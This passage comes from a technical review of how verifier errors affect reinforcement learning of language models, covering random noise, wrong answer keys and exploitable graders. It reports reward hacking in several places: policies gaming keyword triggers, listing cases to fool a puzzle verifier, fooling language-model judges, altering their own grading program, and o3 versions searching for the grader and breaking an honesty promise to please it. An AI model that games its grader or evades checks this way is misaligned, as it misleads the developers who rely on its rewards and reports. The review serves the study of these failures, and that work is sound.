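Results from other experiments are mostly in the predicted direction. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports the predicted pattern in three model families trained on unit tests with real gaps rather than artificially flipped rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for whole questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when rewards were reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% when none were, and it failed to learn at 50%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theoretical model predicts only slower learning.

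Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which purely random rewards (J = 0) still raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that GRPO's limit on the size of updates amplifies habits the Qwen model already had. Another is that Qwen had seen the benchmark before. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for more than half of them. The dispute is unresolved, but it is a good reason to distrust evidence on noise tolerance that comes from one model family and an old benchmark.

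### Errors that hit a whole group at once

Random errors can affect many answers at once. A failed test server, for example, may misgrade every answer to a prompt. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared four patterns of error on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each. The policy wrote 16 answers per problem, so the results for each problem formed a grid of 16 answers by three tests. Each answer's reward was the share of tests it passed. The researchers flipped single cells, all the results for one answer, all the results for one test, or the whole grid.

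The table gives the validation reward at the end of training with a 10% flip rate, measured with accurate tests. The number of runs is in brackets.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
| The whole grid | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
| One test, for all answers | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
| One answer, on all tests | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
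| Single results | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

Errors shared by the whole group did the least harm in both models, although several rows rest on one or two runs.

The algebra behind the whole-grid result is short. Flipping every reward in a group turns each reward r into 1 − r. The distance of each reward from the group mean changes sign, while the standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage is exactly reversed. Take the group from the first section, where 4 of 16 answers passed, with advantages of +1.73 for those four and −0.58 for the rest. After a flip these become −1.73 and +0.58. If flips happen with probability p, the expected advantage is

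(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At p = 0.2, the four correct answers have an expected advantage of +1.04 and the twelve incorrect ones −0.35. Both are 60% of their values without verifier errors, so the expected update points in the same direction as it would without them. The direction stays the same for any p below 0.5.

This argument holds only if the noise is redrawn each time a problem comes up. In these runs each training problem came up about 33 times, so at p = 0.2 roughly seven of those visits pushed the policy the wrong way and 26 pushed it the right way. A mistaken answer key would push it the wrong way on all 33.

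Flipping verdicts one answer at a time has the same J as flipping the whole group's verdicts together, but it can leave a weaker signal. The expected gap is still proportional to 1 − 2p, but σ is now calculated from the noisy verdicts, and when right answers are rare, random flips make the rewards much more variable. If one answer in 16 is right and p = 0.1, the large-group formula shows that whole-group flips preserve 80% of the clean gap and individual flips preserve 54%. When all 16 answers are wrong, flipping the whole group has no effect because the rewards remain equal and every advantage stays at zero. Individual flips would pass at least one of those answers 81% of the time, and a wrong answer that is the only one to pass gets an advantage of +3.87.

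Plesner and colleagues then varied the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3 8B. Each reward below is the mean of two fixed evaluations late in training, and the intervals are for the difference from clean training, in percentage points.

| Groups flipped | Runs | Reward | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | | |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
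| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

At verifier error rates up to 20%, the average loss is under one point, but the intervals include losses of about three points or more. The intervals also reflect only the variation between runs on the same 90 validation problems, so they give little information about how the policy would do on new problems.

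The lower limit in the 50% row is impossible because the four runs differed so much. Their average is below the untrained model's 0.487. "Neutral" in the theory means that the updates have no preferred direction, but a policy that takes hundreds of large steps in random directions can easily end up worse than it began. The rewards in these runs still carried some information, because the researchers kept a penalty for answers without a code block.

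A smaller trial used graduate-level multiple-choice science questions and a variant of GRPO. Peak scores rose from 0.540 before training to 0.600 with clean rewards, 0.604 with 5% of groups flipped and 0.603 with 30% flipped. The trial had one run per setting, so it is weak evidence that the tolerance extends beyond code.

Plesner and colleagues' September 2026 revision of their paper is more cautious than its title. It does not claim that noise improves learning or set a general threshold for an acceptable verifier. When language models replaced the unit tests as verifiers, the policy's reward peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the judge's own scores kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results. A policy that gets worse as the judge's scores rise is hard to reconcile with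 random error, though a single run per judge can't establish the cause.

### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

In Rad and colleagues' experiment, two verifiers had J = 0.3. The policy trained with the one that made only false negatives scored 16.0%, while the policy trained with the one that made only false positives scored 14.6%. Rad and colleagues connect this difference to the 1/t and 1/t² declines, but those declines imply the opposite order, and they apply near the end of learning, which no run approached.

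The same equation gives a better explanation. If two verifiers have equal J, but one makes only false negatives and the other only false positives, the policy learns faster from the first, which never accepts a wrong answer, while it is right less than half the time. After that, it learns faster from the second. At 12.8% accuracy, the equation predicts learning at 52% of the clean speed with only false negatives and 23% with only false positives.

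This explanation must be incomplete. The formula also gives 52% for the verifier with J = 0.7, whose policy gained almost twice as much as the one trained with false negatives alone. The average accuracy of 12.8% also combines easy and hard prompts, which improve at different speeds.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also found false positives more harmful than false negatives. Over three runs per setting, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks after clean training, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives.

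Plesner and colleagues originally advised developers to prioritise precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, over recall (also called sensitivity). They withdrew that advice in a revision because their experiment couldn't test it. For each group, the software randomly decided whether to turn every pass into a fail and, separately, whether to turn every fail into a pass. If it did only one of these, all the answers got the same reward and the group provided no learning signal. If it did both, the advantages were reversed. With a false-negative rate of 40% and a false-positive rate of 5%, 57% of groups stay intact, 2% are reversed and 41% provide no learning signal. Swapping the two rates gives the same percentages.

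In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude the opposite, that false negatives do more harm. They trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics problems with 36 combinations of error rates, then fitted a formula to the results. For the larger model, the formula predicts that a 30% false positive rate with no false negatives would raise accuracy by 8.5 points. They take this to mean that moderate false positives help and false negatives always hurt. But the same formula predicts a gain of 7.9 points from a 27% false negative rate with no false positives. These predicted gains are more likely to come from a simple curve fitting badly when error rates are near zero than from both kinds of error helping. They also ran each setting only once.

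None of this supports a general preference for one type of error over the other. If errors really are random, the equation suggests that false positives matter more on hard prompts and false negatives matter more on easy ones.

### Can more compute make up for a worse verifier?

If noise only slows learning, a developer should be able to make up the loss with more computation. Mitsuhashi and colleagues tested this by sampling 8, 16 or 32 answers per prompt. In their fitted formula for the larger model, each doubling of the number of answers adds 3.4 points of accuracy, so going from 8 to 32 adds about 7. Flipping 40% of all verdicts lowers accuracy by about 18 points. More answers helped at every noise level, but the gap between clean and noisy training remained.

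A large enough increase in computation could still outweigh noise. In further runs, the larger model did better with 30% of verdicts flipped and 64 answers per prompt than with perfect verdicts and 4 answers.

The study is a useful guide to ordinary training, but it doesn't refute the theory. Sampling more answers makes each update less erratic, whereas "rate, not fate" is about taking more steps. The researchers stopped every run after one pass through the data because training rewards had already levelled off, which suggests that more steps might not have helped either.

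One possible reason is a KL penalty, a common addition to the training objective that pulls the policy back towards the model it started from. Rad and colleagues switched it off, while Mitsuhashi and colleagues used a small one. In the theory, the penalty changes the outcome of learning as well as its speed. The pull gets stronger as the policy moves away from the starting model, and learning stops where the pull balances the push from the rewards. That push is weaker when the verifier is noisier, so learning stops closer to the starting model.

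Suppose the policy in the running example starts at 40% accuracy, and the penalty is just strong enough to stop clean training at 90%. With Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.8, the same penalty would stop it at about 84%, and more steps would not close the gap. Gupta and Joshi use this effect to help explain experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, where random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. Weakening the penalty would bring both stopping points closer to 100%, but it would also make it easier for the policy to exploit any errors that are not random.

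## What systematic verifier errors do to learning

The J threshold in the previous section holds for random errors, which a policy can't learn to trigger. If a verifier's errors depend on what an answer contains, the policy can learn to give wrong answers even when J is well above zero at the start of training.

### A good average can hide an exploit

In the running example, 600 of every 1,000 answers are wrong, and the verifier accepts 120 of those. Suppose 20 of the 600 belong to a type it always accepts, such as answers that open with a certain confident phrase. It then accepts 100 of the other 580, or about 17%. Se, Sp and J are unchanged.

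| Type of answer | Share of answers | Average reward | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 0.90 | +0.84 |
| Wrong, always accepted | 2% | 1.00 | +1.04 |
| Other wrong | 58% | 0.17 | −0.62 |

The policy that earns the most reward gives only answers of the always-accepted type and is never right.

To see how training might get there, suppose that each type's share grows or shrinks in proportion to the gap between its average reward and the mean reward. Dividing this gap by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, changes how fast the shares move but not the path they follow.

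| | Start | Highest accuracy | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 90% | 50% |
| Wrong, always accepted | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| Other wrong | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Pass rate | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| J | 0.7 | 0 | −0.1 |

At first, correct answers replace the wrong ones that the verifier usually rejects, as intended. The type of wrong answer it always accepts then makes up a growing share of those that remain, so specificity falls. The threshold for random errors still applies at each step, but J now changes during training. Accuracy peaks when J reaches zero, while the pass rate rises throughout.

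Ordinary gradient updates change rare types of answer more slowly than this simple rule does, so the decline could begin much later, or training could end before it begins.

Wrong answers can also take over when they earn no more than correct ones. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, so that both kinds earn a reward of 1. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They show that q grows whenever

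(h − g) · (g − n) + q × |h − g|² > 0

Here g, h and n are the directions in the space of the model's weights that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers, respectively. The first term is positive if whatever separates correct answers from rejected ones also separates accepted wrong answers from correct ones. For example, correct answers may be more detailed than rejected ones, and accepted wrong answers more detailed still. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so an error that is already common tends to become more common.

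In their simulations of a simple task, the outcome depended on the starting value of q. When q started at 10%, accuracy and pass rate both rose. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

They also trained a small language model to rewrite a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made this outcome likely by first fine-tuning the model on data in which 30% of the examples copied the hint.

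No one could have detected the failure from the training record alone. Moya and colleagues prove that the same prompts, answers, verdicts and weight updates would occur if every accepted answer were correct, so an alarm based on them would sound equally often in both cases. The proof doesn't cover monitors that use outside knowledge about correctness, such as a person who reads the answers.

### Planting errors in an arithmetic task

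Egashira and colleagues chose a task that let them fully control the verifier's errors. The model adds and subtracts three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using 64 questions per step and four answers per question. Every question was new, so they could measure accuracy and verifier error during training on questions the policy hadn't seen.

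They introduced one kind of error at a time into an otherwise exact verifier. The table gives accuracy after training on 500 further questions, with 16 answers to each.

| Verifier error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
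| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

They classify the outcomes as delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused delay. A policy that loses rewards for using a certain format can stop using it, and the verifier then grades its answers correctly. This worked even when the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the software that identified the language. "Delay" understates the effect on OLMo when half of its right answers were rejected at random, since it was still more than 13 points behind when training ended.

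When the verifier accepted near misses, the policy reached a plateau. By about step 50, nearly all the answers were close enough that the verifier was accepting almost every wrong one, so there were almost no differences in reward within a group for the policy to learn from. Rewarding the word "Certainly" also led to a plateau. The policy put the word at the start of answers that were otherwise mostly sound, and then had little more reward to gain from getting the arithmetic right.

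Rewarding the keyword "Python" made accuracy collapse to far below its starting level. The policy wrote a short program followed by an invented number, which it presented as the program's output, rather than just inserting the word into its usual working. Each reward for the keyword also reinforced this way of answering, which almost never gave the right result.

The pattern was the same across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model behaved differently. It never wrote "python", so that error had no effect on it, but training with a verifier that accepted near misses lowered its accuracy.

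### Why the initial error rate was a poor guide

To explain why one keyword caused a plateau and another a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage, computed with an exact verifier, of the answers that contain the trigger. A positive value means that these answers are right more often than other answers to the same questions.

If a policy is right 40% of the time, a correct answer has a true advantage of about +1.22 and a wrong one about −0.82. Answers containing a certain phrase then have an average true advantage of about +0.20 if 50% of them are right, and about −0.20 if 30% are.

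They then trained OLMo about 60 more times, each time with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. All the phrases came from the untrained model's own answers, where each appeared between 5% and 15% of the time. Four of the runs show the main pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
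| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Before training, the first two verifiers would have accepted roughly the same share of wrong answers. But "to the result" is part of a normal sentence about adding numbers, while a policy that learned to write "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was also associated with wrong answers, but it was rarer and disappeared as the policy learned to answer correctly without it.

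A trigger with a negative conditional advantage may do no harm if it is rare, but can ruin the policy if it is common. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage tend to spread even if they are rare, because the policy learns them along with correct answers, and they lead to a plateau.

In other experiments, too, the initial error rate did not predict the outcome. In one, the verifier accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but final accuracy was worse than when near misses on both sides passed, especially for OLMo, probably because a one-sided tolerance steadily pushes the policy's answers in one direction. The verifier that rejected English had a false-negative rate close to 1 at the start, but it only delayed learning.

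The effect also depends on how reliably the verifier makes the error. When it rewarded wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, neither policy collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy recovered after an initial fall. At 50%, neither policy exploited the word. These results fit the calculation at the start of this section. Correct answers always passed in this experiment, so once a policy can do arithmetic, solving the problem earns more reward than a trick that works 80% of the time.

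Conditional advantage is useful for explaining results but hard to use for forecasting in practice, because someone has to know which trigger to look for and have an exact verifier for at least a sample of answers. All the evidence for conditional advantage comes from one arithmetic task with planted errors.

### Leaky tests for real programs

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examines naturally occurring verifier errors. Some wrong programs pass the three or so tests that come with each problem in MBPP, the Python problem set that Plesner and colleagues also used. A later project, MBPP+, added about 105 tests per problem. The study trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 problems with either the original tests or the extra ones as the verifier. It did five runs of 400 steps with each verifier and fixed its main analyses in advance.

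The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but on 292 held-out problems the policy trained on them scored only 0.20 points below the other policy. The upper 95% confidence limit on that gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5 points set in advance as the largest gap that would count as minor. Even a gap within that margin could matter, because training added only about two or three points to the model's accuracy. A loss of 0.75 points would be around a third of the gain on some of these problems.

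The study audited all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that 47.57% were wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%), so their rewards were undeserved. Most of the others had failed because of faults in the extra tests, invalid test inputs, differences in convention or time limits. The estimate started at 69% and fell as the auditors identified more of these causes, so treating the larger test suite as a perfect reference would have been misleading.

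The share of rewards going to false passes reached its long-run level within the first few steps and stayed there, but it should have grown if the policy had been learning to exploit the tests. The untrained model also produced the same kinds of wrong output. On 9 of the 11 problems with the most persistent errors, its false passes contained the typical wrong result at least as often as the trained policy's did. In the largest group of truly wrong programs, all 55 were different, so the policy had not settled on one program that passed.

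The study concludes that training selected for errors the model already made and did not teach it new ones. Two other small models gave similar results, and their share of undeserved rewards didn't grow in further runs of 800 steps. For one of them, however, those runs had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points.

A simple check before training predicted which problems would produce undeserved rewards. The study sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured the share that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These rates had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of undeserved rewards during training, but they did not reliably predict harm to the policy. On held-out problems with leaky tests, the policy trained on the original tests did 1.6 points worse with the first model but 1.4 points better with another.

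### Verifiers for mathematics

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) directly compared a verifier that rejects correct mathematics answers with one that a policy can fool. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a retitled version of their paper on rule-based checkers, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with several verifiers. More than 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct, so almost all the rules' errors were false negatives. Training with the rules alone raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 41.0% to 55.0%.

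A small language model then rechecked every answer that the rules rejected. With an off-the-shelf model, accuracy reached 57.3%, and training took about a quarter longer. The 2.3-point gap did not close with further training, so false negatives did more than delay learning, at least within the length of these runs.

To improve the second opinion, the researchers fine-tuned the small model on examples of good grading. On the answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its sensitivity from 0.49 to 0.62. But the policy trained with this better grader peaked at 55.6%, lower than with the original grader, because the policy had learned to produce patterns that the fine-tuned grader mistook for correct answers. The policy's training reward kept rising while its reward according to GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a more trustworthy judge, fell.

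In tests, meaningless text and similar patterns fooled graders that write out their reasoning before a verdict, whether or not they had been fine-tuned. Graders trained to give only a verdict were much harder to fool, and a policy trained with one of them showed no sign of exploiting it.

Gupta and Joshi describe two more cases in which policies exploited language-model judges. In one, 94% of a policy's answers became the same stock phrase. In the other, 5 of 10 training runs on the same mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. All 10 runs used the same judge, so chance plays a large part in whether a policy finds an exploit.

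Xin's September 2026 audit of four checkers included no training, but the findings of Egashira and colleagues suggest how the checkers' errors might affect learning. Wrong rejections over a stray space or full stop should mainly delay learning, because a policy can learn to leave these out. The policy would also adapt to the quirks of its particular checker, which vary widely even within one software library, where two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewritten answers. If a checker can't parse any form of the right answer, as with some sets and intervals, the policy has nothing to learn from.

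The same audit's lenient checker, which has a tolerance of one part in ten thousand, is more worrying. When Egashira and colleagues tried that tolerance on their instruction-tuned model, it caused a plateau, and every looser tolerance they tried caused a collapse. But their answers had several decimal places, which leaves room for many more near misses than small whole-number answers do.

### Listing cases instead of finding the rule

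*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and has to find the rule behind the labels, such as that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. The verifier checked only whether the proposed rule gave the right label for each train in the puzzle, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

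To catch such answers, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and tested each answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names does not. The table shows how many of 1,000 puzzles each model "solved" only under the original names.

| Model | Lists accepted as rules |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | more than 80 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 |
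| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B and 7B | 0 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral models | 0 |

Lists were much more common on hard puzzles than on easy ones. Helff and colleagues attribute them to RLVR because none of the models they classify as trained without it produced any. This comparison is suggestive at best, because OpenAI has not published how it trained the GPT models, and two of the OLMo models were trained with RLVR but produced no lists. The most informative comparison is between OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3.1 32B, which differ mainly in that the newer model had more reinforcement learning.

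Helff and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles, one with the original verifier and one with the stricter verifier that renamed the trains. For about 250 steps, the first copy earned similar rewards under both verifiers. After that, its reward kept rising under the original verifier but levelled off under the stricter one. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy never developed a gap. Each verifier had only one run, but the contrast is large and the runs differed only in the verifier.

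### Selecting old errors or teaching new ones

The leaky-test study found no growth in undeserved rewards over 400 or even 800 steps, while the policy in the train puzzles began to exploit its verifier after 250. The models and tasks differ in many ways, but the most important difference is probably the kind of error. A wrong program that passes three tests for one MBPP problem is no use on the next problem. But listing the trains works on every puzzle, and so do the keyword in the arithmetic task and the stock phrase given to a weak judge on their own prompts. Each reward for such a trick makes the policy more likely to use it on other prompts, so it can spread much faster.

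An exploit that goes from very rare to almost universal during training is a new behaviour for practical purposes, even if the first example occurred by chance. GRPO can reinforce only answers that the policy has sampled, so in one sense training always selects from what the model already does. The untrained OLMo model may occasionally have listed trains too, but Helff and colleagues don't report how often it did.

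Some exploits also need practice. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the policy could alter the program that graded it. Its early attempts failed and it went back to doing the task as intended, but later in training it tried again and succeeded. Training does not seem to have merely selected an existing error in this case.

Earlier training can supply the first examples of cheating. In another study in the same survey, researchers fine-tuned six models on sample solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Such examples are not necessary, since two of eight models learned to cheat without that fine-tuning.

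Auditing the untrained model's answers is therefore useful for finding errors tied to particular prompts, but much less reliable for finding general tricks, because a few hundred samples can easily miss an answer that occurs once in 10,000. The policy in the arithmetic experiment gave 128,000 answers during training, so it would have sampled such an answer about a dozen times even if its frequency had stayed the same.

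### Learning what the grader wants

Beyond individual exploits, a policy might also learn the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to observe because a model whose goal is to satisfy its grader behaves identically to one whose goal is to help its user, as long as the grader rewards helpful behaviour.

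The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which graders prefer one style of code and users prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the two copies then write different code, the difference shows whose wishes the model follows. The documents had to cover users as well as graders, because a model might otherwise infer that users want whatever graders reward. The method gave the right result on three models that the researchers had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership.

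They applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed graders reward finished tasks | Broke the promise when it believed graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
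| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader over users or leadership, though the trend varied between tests. When the documents set users against leadership, with no grader involved, the results changed little during training, which suggests that the trend isn't simply due to later versions absorbing documents better.

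The study doesn't show that verifier errors caused this trend. Reward-seeking could grow even with a flawless verifier, because the rewards wouldn't penalise it, though errors may strengthen it. The researchers also tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests. Switching the grader's supposed preference changed its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

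Reward-seeking would weaken the protection a developer gets when an exploit in the verifier is rare. The policies in the arithmetic experiment had to find a trigger by chance before training could reinforce it, but a model that reasons about its grader can search for one. Some versions of o3 already did something similar, searching for the grading program or opening it in up to a third of their attempts at tests designed to reveal reward-seeking.

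## What wrong answer keys do to learning

A wrong answer key is a systematic error confined to one prompt. Right answers to that prompt never pass, and one particular wrong answer always does. By contrast, if a checker's errors are random and its J is positive, right answers still pass more often than wrong ones.

### The prompt's own J

Suppose a prompt has a wrong key and the policy answers it as follows.

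| Type of answer | Share of answers | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 0 | −0.42 |
| Wrong, matches the key | 15% | 1 | +2.38 |
| Other wrong | 45% | 0 | −0.42 |

The checker accepts no correct answers, so its sensitivity on this prompt is 0. It accepts 15 of every 60 wrong answers, so its specificity is 0.75 and J is −0.25. In general, a wrong key gives

J = −(share of wrong answers that match the key)

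which can't be positive. Updates on this prompt alone would make the keyed error more and more common.

A dataset's average can hide such prompts. If 100 of 1,000 prompts have keys like this one and the other 900 are graded perfectly, average sensitivity is 0.9, average specificity is 0.975 and average J is 0.875. Random errors with that J would slow learning slightly on every prompt. Here, J is 1 on 900 prompts and −0.25 on the other 100. Further passes through the data repeat the same 100 mistakes.

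If the policy never gives the keyed answer, every answer fails, so the prompt's J is zero and the policy learns nothing from it. A misprint, such as 3,417 for 3,471, usually has this effect. A key that gives a triangle's area as base times height, without halving, is more dangerous, because the policy sometimes makes the same mistake and is rewarded for it.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call the harmless-looking kind of key inactive and the misleading kind active. They define a key as inactive if the policy has no chance of producing it, but language models give almost any string some probability, so the difference is one of degree. If the policy gives the keyed answer 1% of the time, about 15% of groups of 16 sampled answers will contain a match, and the update will strongly reinforce that wrong answer.

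### The 2025 evidence for robustness

Two 2025 studies seemed to show that wrong rewards hardly matter. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), who ran the random-reward experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B described earlier, also trained the model on wrong keys. They took the model's most common answer to each training problem, kept only the problems where a checker marked that answer wrong, and used those wrong answers as keys. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 24.1 points from 49.4%. It rose by 29.1 points with true keys, and by 13.8 points when any answer in the right format was rewarded.

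They suggest that many of the wrong keys were close to the truth, so the policy still earned rewards for mostly sound reasoning. A wrong key may also work partly as a format reward, since the checker must find a final answer before comparing it with the key.

Much of the gain came from the model's existing habit of writing Python code. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run it, and these answers were right more often than the rest. Spurious rewards raised the share above 90%. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4%. Rewarding the word "python" ruined the policy in the arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, but it improved accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math because that model's answers were more often right when they included code.

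The gains were much smaller on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model. True keys had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models mostly did not benefit from wrong keys on any benchmark. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in capability.

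In the experiment described earlier, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500. They also tried rewarding phrases such as "First I need to" without checking the answer. Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then fell as the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space. They conclude that the model had learned to reason before this training, and that even answers with a wrong result contain reasoning worth reinforcing.

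However, the size of these gains is misleading. Lv and colleagues' untrained model scored about 5%, but Shao and colleagues measured the same model at 41.6% with a different prompt. More than half of the rise to 72% may therefore reflect ability that a better prompt would have revealed without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found the same problem in most of the seven popular papers they reviewed, including *Spurious Rewards*. These papers reported scores for untrained models that were well below official or standardised ones, and some trained models did worse than a properly tested untrained model.

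Reversing the rewards for a question also differs from giving it a wrong key, because it rewards every wrong answer instead of just one. Lv and colleagues show 150 training steps, which covered about 19,200 questions from a set of 57,000, so the policy was unlikely to train on the same reversed question twice.

Researchers still disagree about why spurious rewards work. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes this to leaked test questions, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the rewards activate shortcuts to memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) looks for an explanation that doesn't depend on leaked data.

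### Wrong keys that were right

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (March 2026), Zhu and Kang challenged the evidence on wrong keys. They checked 20 of the supposedly wrong keys from *Spurious Rewards* and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original dataset listed only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognise the listed answer written in a different form.

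To clean the whole set, they asked GPT-5 Pro for every valid answer to each problem, then used a rule-based checker and a GPT-5 judge to find keys that matched any of those answers. They revised the judge's instructions after checking 100 of its decisions by hand, then found no errors in a new sample of 100. The process removed 16.4% of the keys and left 12,769 problems.

This contamination is to be expected, because keeping only the answers a checker rejects concentrates its mistakes. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 problems right, and the checker rejects 14% of those right answers, the rate that Huang and colleagues found for rule-based checkers. It rejects 84 right answers along with the 400 wrong ones, so 17% of the "wrong" set is right. If a stronger model got 900 problems right, the same checker would reject 126 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and more than half of the "wrong" set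 would be right.

Zhu and Kang also measured their figure against an imperfect reference. They call it a minimum, but their method deliberately errs towards removing keys, so if GPT-5 Pro listed a wrong answer as valid, they may have discarded a key that really was wrong. A valid answer missing from GPT-5 Pro's list, however, would leave a right key in the set. The first sample hints at this, since 8 out of 20 would be unusually high if the true share were 16.4%.

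When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the cleaned set, wrong keys gave lower accuracy than true ones by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another American mathematics competition. Training on wrong keys did no better than rewarding the format alone. The AIME and AMC sets included tests newer than the model, so memorised questions can't explain the whole gap.

The damage was larger when the model had several attempts at each problem, where the policy trained on wrong keys scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model. Its answers were also shorter, averaging 932 tokens on AIME, compared with 1,343 after training on true keys.

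These were the most harmful kind of active key because they came from the model's own most common mistakes. The policy's average reward was 149% higher on the wrong keys than on clean data, and its answers became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". A developer watching only the pass rate would have thought that training was going better on the wrong keys.

In the same study, training on keys that were random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 left accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's, even though training was stopped early. This is compatible with the gains from random rewards in *Spurious Rewards*, where a coin flip decided each reward, so no answer was consistently favoured.

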